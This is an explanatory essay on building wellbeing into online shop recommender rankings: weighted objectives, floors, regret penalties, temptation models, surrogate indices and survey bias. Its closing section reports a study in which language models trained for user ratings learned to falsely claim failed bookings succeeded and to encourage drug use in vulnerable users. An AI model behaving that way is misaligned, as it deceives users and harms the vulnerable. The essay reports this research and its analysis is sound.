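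Experts' opinions about what people undervalue can be wrong too. Before the Kibera trial, Whillans and West asked 30 current and aspiring policymakers which kind of aid they would fund, and 26 chose cash over the time-saving programme. Whillans and West took this as a sign that policymakers undervalue time-saving services, but in the trial these services did no better than cash.

A shop also has an interest in selling products that earn it more money. If it can overrule what customers ask for in the name of "wellbeing", it may conclude that those products, such as expensive mattresses, are good for people. Customers also can't challenge a decision to rank a product lower if they can't see the reason for it.

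Defenders of ranking products by wellbeing can answer that products must appear in some order, and that a ranking based on purchases prompted by countdown clocks does not respect customers' judgement either. This shows that no ranking is neutral, but not that a shop may impose its own idea of a good life.

A better reply is to use shoppers' own later judgements. If most buyers of a gadget say after three months that they would not buy it again, a shop that ranks it lower is passing on their opinion. This still favours buyers' later judgements over their earlier ones, which is not always fair. Someone still paying for a December holiday in February may forget how badly they needed it. The judgements also come from other people, so a shopper who searches for the gadget by name should still find it easily.

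Letting people choose their own goals is less open to the objection. Anderson and colleagues want a wellbeing mode that users opt into, with stated objectives and reasons for any pushback, which users could overrule. A shopper might ask for help keeping spending under 200 a month, or for no clothing offers after ten at night. The people who most need such a mode may never turn it on, but the high use of limits in the phone experiment suggests many would accept help if someone guided them through the settings.

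The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a way to judge inconsistent choices without deciding which ones reflect the person's true preferences. On their approach, a pan is better for someone than a gadget if the person never chooses the gadget when the pan is also available. If the choice changes when a countdown clock appears, the method doesn't rank the two, but it can still give a range for how much the shopper gains or loses. For example, if a shopper would pay up to 24 for the gadget with the clock and up to 14 without it, buying it at 20 leaves them somewhere between 6 worse off and 4 better off.

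Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the range by discarding choices people made while misunderstanding what was on offer. If the clock falsely showed that the price would rise at midnight, only the −6 would remain. If the clock was accurate, discarding the choice is harder to justify, and a weaker form of the paternalism objection applies again. Allcott and colleagues face it too, since their correction gives priority to the limits people set in advance over how they then use their phones. The more erratic someone's choices are, the less we can learn from the method, so it may be least informative about compulsive buyers.

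### The cost in privacy

The most informative measures require the most sensitive data. A shop needs bank or credit records to see buyers' debt, and it has to track their mood by asking repeatedly or guessing from what they type and when. The same data would also help the shop sell. Sad people pay more, so the shop could use signs of sadness to decide whom to charge more.

A shop can compare two rankings without this much surveillance. The purchase ratings that Stenlund and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of 0.96 on a five-point scale. With that much variation, a shop needs about 5,800 answers from the customers shown each ranking to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points. It could ask a small random sample of customers and have an outside body hold the answers, so that no customer's answers affect what the shop shows them. Helping a particular person in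 trouble does require someone to know about that person's debts. Their bank already knows, and it could offer to block certain payments without telling the shop why.

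## Writing consumer wellbeing into the objective function

A shop that has estimated how much buyers gain from each product can use the estimate to rank products. It can add the gain to revenue, keep the average gain above a minimum, subtract a penalty for signs of regret, or stop showing some products to some people. The choice among these methods matters most for the few shoppers who find certain products hardest to resist.

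The durable pan (A), flash-sale gadget (B) and household refill (C) from the earlier example illustrate each formula. The buyer's gain is what the product is worth to them after months of ownership, minus its price. Production costs are zero unless stated otherwise, so the shop's gain equals its revenue.

| Product | Chance of purchase | Revenue per showing | Buyer's gain per purchase | Buyer's gain per showing |
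|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, durable pan | 0.05 | 2.00 | 15 | 0.75 |
| B, flash-sale gadget | 0.15 | 3.00 | −8 | −1.20 |
| C, household refill | 0.10 | 1.50 | 5 | 0.50 |

Now suppose that one shopper in twenty is vulnerable to flash sales and buys the gadget with probability 0.45, three times the usual chance. Buying it still leaves the shopper 8 worse off, and the figures for the pan and the refill are the same as for everyone else. Showing the gadget to one of these shoppers therefore brings in 9.00 on average and leaves the shopper 3.60 worse off.

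### Adding the buyer's gain to the seller's

Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose that a shop should maximise the buyer's and seller's gains added together. The buyer gains the difference between the most they would pay and the price, and the seller gains the price. The price cancels out, which leaves

score = P(purchase) × willingness to pay

The researchers, who work at the advertising company Criteo, model a shopper who knows only part of the catalogue and a recommender that shows them more of it. The shopper buys the product whose price is furthest below the most they would pay for it, or leaves without buying. The system learns from past choices how much a product appeals to a shopper and how much a higher price puts that shopper off. If a product has an appeal of 6 and each unit of price takes away 0.2, the shopper would pay up to 6 /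 0.2 = 30.

The researchers could not tell from real sales data what people would have been willing to pay, so they tested the method on simulated shoppers. In a 2024 workshop version, Heymann and colleagues report that the method produced over 30% more total gain than standard methods.

If the shop uses each product's value after months of ownership, the pan scores 0.05 × 55 = 2.75, the refill 2.00 and the gadget 1.80, so the gadget drops from first place to last.

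But Heymann and colleagues infer willingness to pay from what people choose at the moment of buying. Everyone who buys the gadget is willing to pay at least 20 for it at that moment, so it scores at least 0.15 × 20 = 3.00. If people judge the pan and the refill correctly when they buy, the pan still scores 2.75 and the gadget ranks first. The measure therefore includes the effect of temptation, which it should correct for. Heymann and colleagues assume that shoppers are rational, so in their model there is no temptation to correct for.

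Rankings based on this kind of surplus may differ little from rankings based on revenue. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2022) used records of Expedia hotel searches from 2012 and 2013. About 30% of the searches listed hotels in random order, which helped separate a hotel's appeal from the effect of its position. Greminger estimated travellers' preferences and simulated new rankings. Compared with a random order, a ranking designed for revenue raised revenue by 10.54% and left the average traveller who booked better off by $9.30. For a ranking designed for consumer welfare, the gains were 5.88% and $12.20. Earlier studies of the same data found larger conflicts between the two goals, which Greminger attributes to their models underestimating how much a hotel's position affects bookings.

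Greminger concludes that a platform can serve consumers by maximising the number of transactions, which is easier to measure than welfare. However, Greminger infers welfare from people's choices, so the study cannot detect bookings that travellers later regretted. Maximising the number of purchases ranks the gadget first among the three products.

Adding the buyer's gain to the shop's still fails vulnerable shoppers, even when value is measured after months. Each gadget sale leaves the buyer 8 worse off and earns the shop 20, for a net gain of 12. The gadget therefore scores 0.45 × 12 = 5.40 for these shoppers, almost twice as much as the pan. If the shop showed them the gadget and everyone else the pan, the average buyer's gain would still be positive, at 0.53 per showing.

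Setting production costs to zero exaggerates this problem. If each product cost half its price to make, the gadget would score only 0.90 for vulnerable shoppers and the pan 1.75. Heymann and colleagues say a shop could subtract such costs. For digital goods, though, the cost of one more sale is close to zero.

This formula has no weight to adjust. Its designers have already decided that a unit of money counts the same whether the shop or the buyer gets it.

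### Choosing a weight

A shop can also give the buyer's gain a weight, w:

score = revenue + w × buyer's gain

| Weight w | Pan | Refill | Gadget, most shoppers | Gadget, vulnerable shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.75 | 2.40 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

Setting the weight w on the buyer's gain to 0 gives the ordinary revenue objective, and setting it to 1 gives the sum that Heymann and colleagues propose. For most shoppers, the pan scores higher than the gadget once w exceeds about 0.51, because choosing the pan lowers revenue by 1.00 and raises the buyer's gain by 1.95. The refill never scores highest, because the pan brings in more revenue and gives the buyer a larger gain.

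For vulnerable shoppers, the pan scores higher than the gadget only when the weight w exceeds about 1.61. If w is between 0.51 and 1.61, a personalised system would protect 95% of customers but always show the gadget to the 5% it harms most.

*Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026), which re-ranks products with one adjustable weight on their carbon footprint, suggests how a single weight on wellbeing might work in a real catalogue. Most products have no footprint label, so the study had to estimate footprints, as a shop would have to estimate wellbeing. Re-ranking could often cut the footprint of recommended products substantially before the quality of recommendations dropped sharply. The size of the possible cut varied with the product category and the recommendation model, so one value of w may not suit both pans and cosmetics.

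In most shops, engineers would set w, as they do the other weights in the ranking score, but *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a system that searches automatically for ranking weights that raise sales value. If such a system controlled w, it would keep w below 0.51, since revenue from most shoppers is 3.00 per showing below that point and 2.00 above it. Someone would have to fix w and prevent the system from changing it.

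Governments can also try to influence the weights. In 2026, Chinese ministries called on platforms to give product quality and service reputation more weight when deciding which sellers get visitors, as Li, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*.

Li and colleagues also show that a well-meant reward can backfire once sellers respond to it. In their model, shoppers look at one product at a time and decide whether to keep searching. If the ranking rewards low prices more strongly, each seller has more reason to cut its price. But the ranking may send fewer shoppers to a more expensive product that would suit them better. Shoppers then expect less from further searching and settle sooner, so sellers lose fewer customers by charging more, and under some conditions every price rises.

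Rewarding quality works better in the model if products cost the same to make and are equally likely to suit a given buyer. Prices then fall or stay the same, and shoppers are better off. The average price paid can still rise because more people buy the better, more expensive product, in which case a regulator who looked only at average prices would think the reform had failed.

A platform that gives weight to consumers in its objective may also not reward everything they like in its ranking. In a version with two types of seller, rewarding both quality and low prices is never the platform's best choice, even when its objective includes consumer surplus. The platform can always earn more by weakening the reward for low prices and adjusting the reward for quality so that shoppers are no worse off.

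### Setting a floor

A shop can avoid choosing w by maximising revenue on the condition that the average buyer's gain does not fall below zero. *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (2024) describes a similarly structured system that maximises purchases while keeping cancellations, returns and review ratings within set limits.

Leave the vulnerable shoppers aside for a moment. Always showing the gadget would break the condition, and always showing the pan would leave 0.75 to spare. The shop earns most by mixing them. If the gadget gets a share s of the showings and the pan gets the rest,

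average buyer's gain = 0.75 − 1.95 × s

This reaches zero when s is about 0.38. Revenue is then 2.00 + 0.38 = 2.38 per showing.

Relaxing the floor slightly would raise the shop's revenue. Moving one showing in a hundred from the pan to the gadget adds 0.01 to average revenue and takes 0.0195 from the average buyer's gain, so the shop earns about 0.51 more for each unit of buyer's gain it gives up. This equals the weight at which the pan overtakes the gadget. At that weight, both products score 2.38, so any mix of the two has the same weighted sum. A system using the weighted sum would always show the gadget at a lower weight and always the pan at a higher one. Only this weight is therefore consistent with the mix that the floor produces.

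*Ranking with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses the general mathematical result behind this, called duality, which gives every constraint a weight. The weight is positive only if the constraint limits how well the system can do on its main goal. Without the countdown clock, for example, the pan would lead on revenue anyway, so the floor would cost the shop nothing and its weight would be zero. *Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) describes a training method in which a secondary goal likewise gets no weight until the system breaks the limit set for that goal.

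Whoever sets the floor therefore strongly influences the weight, even if they never see it. In *ACT* (2025), which concerns video rather than shopping, people explicitly set minimum levels for the secondary measures, and the software finds the smallest weights that meet them. Raising the floor in the example from 0 to 0.50 would cut the gadget's share of showings from 38% to 13%.

Some systems enforce constraints only loosely. In *Let the Agent Steer*, the penalty grows with the square of the violation, so the penalty for breaking a limit by 10% is a hundred times as large as for breaking it by 1%. This prevents large violations but allows small ones. If the shop subtracted 5 × shortfall² from average revenue instead of enforcing the floor strictly, it would show the gadget 41% of the time, and shoppers would lose 0.05 per showing on average.

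Even a strict floor can allow much harm. With the best mix, 1,000 showings lead to about 58 gadget sales and 31 pan sales. The gadget buyers lose 8 each and the pan buyers gain 15 each, so the average gain is zero, but about two-thirds of buyers are worse off.

The result is worse when vulnerable shoppers are included. Switching one of them from the pan to the gadget earns the shop an extra 7.00 and leaves the shopper 4.35 worse off, which is 1.61 in revenue for each unit of harm, compared with only 0.51 for anyone else. The shop therefore earns most by showing the gadget to vulnerable shoppers every time and to everyone else 29% of the time, which still keeps the average gain at exactly zero. A separate floor for each shopper would limit the gadget to 17% of a vulnerable shopper's showings, but the shop would need a good estimate of each person's gains and losses.

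### Penalties for regret, returns and repeat purchases

A shop that can't estimate a product's later value in money can subtract a penalty for signs that a purchase went badly. A penalty for regret could take the form

score = P(purchase) × (price − k × P(regret))

where k is the cost the system assigns to each regretted sale. Suppose 60% of gadget buyers and 10% of pan buyers later say they would not make the same purchase again. For most shoppers, the pan overtakes the gadget once k exceeds about 11.8. For vulnerable shoppers, k has to exceed about 26, more than the gadget's price, because they buy it so readily. The shop chooses k, and also decides how to ask about regret.

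A retailer can track returns without surveying customers. Amazon says that its search ranking considers "measures of post-purchase satisfaction like return rates", but doesn't say how much weight they carry. A penalty on returns would miss milder regret, because customers keep a product they regret buying if returning it is more hassle than keeping it, as in the model of *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024).

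Penalising returns can also reward a shop for making them difficult. Suppose the buyers of a gadget fall into four equal groups that would lose 2, 6, 10 and 14 by keeping it. If the hassle of returning it is equivalent to a loss of 5, three groups send it back and the average loss, including the hassle, is 4.25. If the shop raises the hassle to 12, only one group sends it back. The return rate falls from 75% to 25%, which reduces the penalty, but the average loss rises to 7.50. People who hide their purchases from their families, or who can't face opening the parcels, may be the least likely to return anything.

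A penalty on rapid repeat purchases more directly targets a growing habit. The shop might subtract 3 from a product's price in the score for every recent purchase the shopper has made in the same category. The pan would then outscore the gadget after three recent gadget purchases for most shoppers, and after six for vulnerable shoppers.

The same penalty would cut the refill's score from 1.50 to 0.60 for a household that had bought it three times, although people are supposed to buy refills repeatedly. So the shop would have to decide what counts as too often in each category. The penalty would also hardly affect someone who buys compulsively across many categories. Penalties on preference shift avoid some of these problems by comparing what shoppers want now with what they wanted before, but they need a model of how people's wants change.

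### Limits that revenue cannot override

With weights and penalties, enough revenue can always outweigh the harm to a buyer, but a hard limit rules out some recommendations however much they would earn. If a shopper sets a budget of 200 a month and has spent 185, the shop can recommend the refill at 15 but not the gadget or the pan, which cost more. The limit applies to that shopper's own spending rather than an average.

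A shop could also remove flash sales from the recommendations of anyone who shows signs of harm. The shop, or a regulator or clinicians advising it, must then decide which signs count. Among 1,000 customers, the detector in the earlier example flagged 40 of the 50 compulsive buyers and 95 other people. The 10 compulsive buyers it missed would still see the ordinary ranking. If the limit only replaces the gadget with the pan, the 95 people flagged by mistake lose very little and may benefit. The mistakes would be much more serious if the shop refused to sell to them, so an unreliable detector is a reason to keep limits mild.

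Limits can also apply to the recommendation instead of the person. Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 people who received recommendations for outings, such as visits to restaurants and museums. An ordinary recommender raised the average benefit of an outing from 0.052 to 0.089, but left 39.7% of people worse off than they would have been without it. When Uğurel and Yabe allowed only recommendations whose expected regret was below a limit, the average benefit rose to 0.242 and the share of people left worse off fell to 31.3%.

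They also tried requiring a minimum probability that the person would benefit. A 60% minimum worked well, but at 90% the system made no recommendations. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many bad recommendations to accept in return for good ones. Amazon says it also sometimes features no offer on a product page, if no seller's offer is good enough to preserve customers' trust.

### A model of enrichment and temptation

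The formulas so far take the chance of purchase as given. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model why people choose things that are bad for them and work out what a recommender should do about it. Their model covers media such as films and videos.

Each item has two properties for a given user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate appeal apart from that value. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

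choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from user to user. The lower it is, the more temptation drives the user's choices. In each round, the user picks one of the recommended items or an outside option, something they could do instead of using the platform. The outside option varies at random. A user can consume each item only once.

The recommender's objective is to maximise the user's expected total enrichment over all rounds, including enrichment from outside options. Recommending the most enriching items does not achieve this, because users may not choose them. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

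The following invented figures apply the model to shopping, with λ = 0.25 and enrichment equal to the buyer's gain.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable pan | 15 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Flash-sale gadget | −8 | 12 | 7.00 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Worse gadget from another shop | −15 | 14 | 6.75 |

Suppose the outside option is to keep the money. If the shop recommends only the pan, the shopper buys it and gains 15. If it recommends the gadget as well, the shopper buys the gadget and loses 8. The extra recommendation makes the shopper 23 worse off. This could not happen in the model of Heymann and colleagues, where shoppers are rational and would ignore the gadget. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, there is no limit to how much harm an extra recommendation can do if the product is tempting enough and bad enough.

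Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is "locally greedy". In each round, the recommender should pick the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round, taking into account what the user will do if they reject it. It does not need to plan ahead. The theorem assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option will come up.

Because users always pick the option with the highest choice score, recommending several items has the same result as recommending only the highest-scoring one. Any strategy is therefore a series of single recommendations, and the proof proceeds by induction on the number of rounds. For one round, the greedy choice is best by definition. If greedy choices are best for some number of rounds, the best plan for one more round must be greedy after its first recommendation. If that first recommendation is not the greedy choice, there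 are two cases. When the greedy strategy would recommend the same item later, the two plans differ only in order. Otherwise, replacing the item with the greedy strategy's next item cannot reduce the expected enrichment.

The greedy strategy can favour the gadget. If the shopper's only alternative were the worse gadget from another shop, they would turn down the pan and lose 15, so recommending the first shop's gadget would save them 7. If the alternative varied between the worse gadget and keeping the money, recommending the first shop's gadget would be better only if the worse one were the alternative more than 77% of the time. This reasoning is logical, but it lets a shop excuse recommending the gadget by claiming that its customers would otherwise buy something worse.

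A platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this with a method that learns from both ratings and choices. They assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people think more carefully when they rate something. They also assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and that the platform knows the average enrichment of those options, for example from surveys.

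In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, the strategy beat every alternative tested. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the outside options, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment, because it kept users away from worse activities. When the platform's items were more tempting but less enriching, recommending by clicks or ratings mainly drew users away from better activities.

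The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It does not record which films a system recommended or which ones people passed over, so they simulated both from the dates of the ratings. They counted films outside their sample as outside options and assumed that ratings equal enrichment. They then estimated how tempting each film was and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their strategy gave the average user more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings or clicks. The paper shows this advantage in a bar chart but does not state its size.

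This is weaker evidence than a test on real viewers. The ratings are real, but the choices come from a simulation built on the same model as the strategy. An average also does not show whether the most easily tempted users benefited.

### What changes when the items are products

A shopper who turns down a recommendation often keeps the money, whereas a film viewer usually finds another way to spend the evening. A recommender that maximises enrichment should therefore more often recommend nothing tempting to shoppers than to film viewers.

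The theorem also fails when the shopper has a limited budget. Suppose a shopper has 40 to spend over two weeks and would keep it if they bought nothing. If the shop recommends the refill, they will buy it with probability 1, and if it recommends the pan, they will buy it with probability 0.3. Under the greedy strategy, the shop recommends the refill in the first week, because its expected gain is 5 and the pan's is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. The shopper then can't afford the pan, so the total gain is 5. If the shop instead recommends the pan first, and the refill only if the shopper turns the pan down, the expected gain is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.

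The model also fails when purchases form habits, because it is built on the assumption that users consume each item only once and that doing so does not change what they want later. This is reasonable for a film or a pan, but not for gadgets that make the shopper want more gadgets. A greedy recommender might show a slightly beneficial product today that leads to harmful purchases next month.

Shoppers can also buy several things at once. Someone who sees the pan and the gadget may buy both, for a total gain of 7 instead of a loss of 8. The extra recommendation still does harm, but less than when it replaces a better choice.

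Shops may find it hardest to accept that the objective gives revenue no weight. Adding revenue would bring back the problem of choosing w. The model offers some help with that choice, because a shop could estimate λ for each shopper by comparing their purchases with their later ratings, then give more weight to the buyer's gain for people with a low λ. But a shop that cared only about sales could use the same estimates to find the customers who were easiest to tempt.

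## Predicting long-term wellbeing from early signals, and how this fails

A shop must rank its products in a fraction of a second, but a buyer may need six months to find out whether a gadget was worth the money. A system that ranks by the buyer's gain therefore has to estimate that gain from what the shop already knows, such as earlier buyers' answers or what customers do in the first days after a purchase.

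### Predicting answers for people who don't give them

In the most direct method, the shop waits a while after the purchase, then asks a small random sample of buyers whether they would still have bought the product. It trains a model to predict their answers from the product, the customer's history and early behaviour. It then uses the model to predict an answer for every customer and product, just as it predicts purchases.

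Media platforms already predict how users would answer questions about single posts or videos, such as "Is this post worth your time?" *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used such surveys. One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, such a model would pick the better-rated of two items about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That can still help over millions of recommendations, but it is a weak basis for deciding what one person should see. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some topics and users than for others.

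Ranking content by what people say they want can give very different results from ranking it by their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The engagement-based ranking chose much angrier tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Re-ranking the collected tweets by what users said they wanted to see made the result less angry and less hostile, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with users' existing views.

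Cunningham and colleagues found that giving weight to content quality often keeps users on a platform longer. They also found that ranking changes rarely affect overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

Shops have published much less. Some use returns, cancellations and review ratings in their rankings, but no shop appears to have published a test of a ranking trained on what buyers say months later.

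### The surrogate index

Instead of waiting six months to learn whether a new ranking is better for buyers, a shop can also use a surrogate index, which combines early signals into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the method in 2019.

Suppose a shop's records show that buyers who use a product in the second week are 6 better off after six months on average, while the others are 3 worse off. Under the old ranking, 60% of buyers use their purchase in the second week. The shop tries a new ranking on randomly chosen customers, and the share rises to 70%. The index is

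old ranking: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

new ranking: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.3

After two weeks, the shop can therefore estimate that the new ranking leaves each buyer 0.9 better off.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate. The first is that the groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the whole effect comes through the early signals, which in the example means that the new ranking changes buyers' later benefit only by changing how many use the product in the second week. The third is that the link between early use and later benefit is the same in the experiment as in the old records.

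The second assumption becomes more plausible if the shop adds more early signals, such as returns and complaints. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the index can still overstate the effect if something else influences both the early signals and the outcome. For example, people who love cooking use a new pan early and get more out of it. If the new ranking leads people who rarely cook to try the pan once, the rise in second-week use will overstate the benefit. In the worst case, the early signal improves while the long-term outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

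The method has done fairly well at predicting business results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable after the first month from estimates based on 18 months of revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the approach at Netflix. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions based on two weeks of data would have agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of the experiments. However, two months is short compared with the life of a pan, and neither study measured whether customers were better off.

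Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, pricing experiments, and games that get more money out of players until they leave. The last two are close to what a shop does when it promotes flash sales, so a shop has less reason than most platforms to trust early results.

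A permanent change also breaks the second assumption by definition. A new ranking that stays in place after the two-week test keeps influencing what people buy, and no signal from those two weeks can capture that later influence.

### Rewarding the system later

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, argued that recommendation suits this approach because it is a series of decisions with long-term effects. In such a system,

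value of showing a product = reward now + discount × value of what is likely to follow

The reward could be the buyer's answer to the delayed question, but each day of delay multiplies its value by the discount, a number between 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.95, an answer after 90 days counts for only 1% of its full value (0.95⁹⁰). At 0.99, it counts for 40%.

A high discount factor makes the system give more weight to later outcomes, but it doesn't identify which recommendations caused them. If a customer's debts have grown after six months, the system cannot easily tell which of the hundreds of products it showed them contributed. Asking the customer about one purchase makes this easier, but the answer may still arrive after the product has gone off sale. The shop could instead predict the answer and reward the system immediately, but the reward would then depend on the quality of the prediction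 again.

Engineers have often chosen rewards that arrive sooner. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) used how far people browsed and how soon they came back as rewards, and tested this with 1,000 simulated users. The paper treats more browsing and quicker returns as signs of growing satisfaction. In a shop, they could also be signs of growing compulsion, like the rising demand for the tempting product T in the earlier example.

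### Holdout groups

In a long-running holdout, a random group of customers keeps the old ranking for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate index works.

Two media examples show why the wait can be worthwhile. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. Both companies measured activity, not wellbeing, so a shop would have to add surveys to its holdout.

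Holdouts take a lot of engineering work, because engineers have to maintain the old system alongside the new one. The new system also keeps changing during the experiment, so a difference measured after two years reflects dozens of updates. A holdout can show that a ranking left buyers worse off on average, but not whether a particular customer will be glad to own a particular pan.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

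Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a method that needs no surveys. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that people keep returning to a platform that benefits them, while the pull of merely tempting content soon fades. In their model, every past visit raises the chance of a new one:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (impulse × b₁e^(−b₁t) + benefit × b₂e^(−b₂t))

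Here t is the time since the past visit. "Impulse" and "benefit" depend on how well the items from that visit matched the person's impulsive tastes and their considered ones. The rates b₁ and b₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and b₁ is larger (in most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1). With those values, less than 2% of the impulse effect is left after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the benefit effect. A burst of quick returns therefore suggests impulse rather than benefit, which would raise visits for longer.

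Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will separate the two effects. They tested their method only on simulated data. Ranking by estimated benefit gave users the highest benefit the simulation allowed. Ranking by engagement gave little more than half that, even when impulsive and considered tastes conflicted only slightly. But when both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not tell the two kinds of taste apart.

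This makes it unsafe for a shop, because a compulsive buyer's urge to buy can last for years. If someone came back every night for months, the system would treat those visits as signs of a large and lasting benefit, and show more of whatever came before them. But someone who is delighted with a pan may have no reason to come back for a year. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction.

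The proof also assumes that what a person sees does not depend on when they visited before. Shops that send a discount to customers who have stayed away for a month break this assumption.

Companies have some evidence for using return visits as a proxy. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) note in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that engagement and variety at Netflix correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and customer retention, but they decline to make precise claims about how much recommendations are worth to users. A shop could test the proxy by giving a random sample of customers the delayed question and a compulsive-buying questionnaire. If the estimated benefit is high for customers who score high on the questionnaire and regret their purchases, the estimate is counting compulsive buying as a benefit.

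### Who answers, and when

Surveys can mislead even if nobody tries to manipulate them. In the earlier example, 60% of gadget buyers and 10% of pan buyers regret their purchase. Suppose 20% of satisfied buyers answer the survey, but only 10% of those with regrets do. Among 1,000 gadget buyers, 80 satisfied buyers and 60 with regrets would answer, so the measured regret rate would be 43%. For the pan it would be about 5%. The penalty for a regretted sale would then have to exceed about 16.2, instead of 11.8, for the pan to score higher than the gadget, so a shop that set it at 14 would keep promoting the gadget.

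Weighting survey answers by age or past spending corrects the bias from missing responses only if those details explain who answers. A better method is to randomly choose some of the people who did not answer and pay them enough that nearly all of them do. If they report more regret than the people who answered the first time, the shop can correct its estimates.

Sampling orders instead of customers also over-represents people who buy often. If compulsive buyers make up 5% of customers and order three times as often as everyone else, they will account for about 14% of a sample of orders. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments can miss people who are inactive at the time. In a shop, these could include people who have stopped buying because they ran out of money.

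The timing of a survey can also change the ranking. Suppose buyers give the gadget 9 out of 10 in the week it arrives and 4 after six months, and give the pan 7 both times. A first-week survey would rank the gadget above the pan. If satisfaction with both products fell by the same amount, an early survey would still rank them correctly.

Fading effects are common on media platforms. When Pinterest tested badges, its number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Workshop participants disagreed about how often such changes would have altered a company's decision. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about AI assistants, citing a year-long study of cancer specialists. Their productivity rose when they began using AI, but their expertise gradually declined, so ratings from the first weeks would have captured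 only the productivity gain.

A shop can find out whether satisfaction fades faster with some products than others by asking separate random groups of buyers how satisfied they are after one week, one month and six months. Using separate groups avoids the risk that people repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

### Learning to get good answers

A system rewarded according to people's answers can learn to influence those answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help booking something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded,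 or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users talked to the model about problems such as drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. This also happened when the background did not describe the person as gullible.

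The researchers tried to prevent this by adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed no change.

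The study used simulated users and fairly small models, and it collected ratings during the conversation. An answer that a buyer gives six months later would be harder to influence. But Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make such manipulation more effective, and a shop's messages could still affect a late survey. For example, the system might learn to send a discount the day before the survey. An outside body could reduce this risk by sending the survey at a time the system cannot predict.

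A recommender could also raise its scores by choosing which customers to sell each product to. Suppose easy-going customers give everything 9 out of 10, while critical customers give the pan 7 and the gadget 5. If equal numbers of each buy the pan, its average is 8. If the system sells the gadget only to easy-going customers, its average is 9. The gadget would look like the better product, even though it leaves its buyers 8 worse off. Showing both products to randomly chosen customers for a while would reveal that the gadget's rating depends on who buys it. The shop could also check whether easy-going customers use the products they rate highly.

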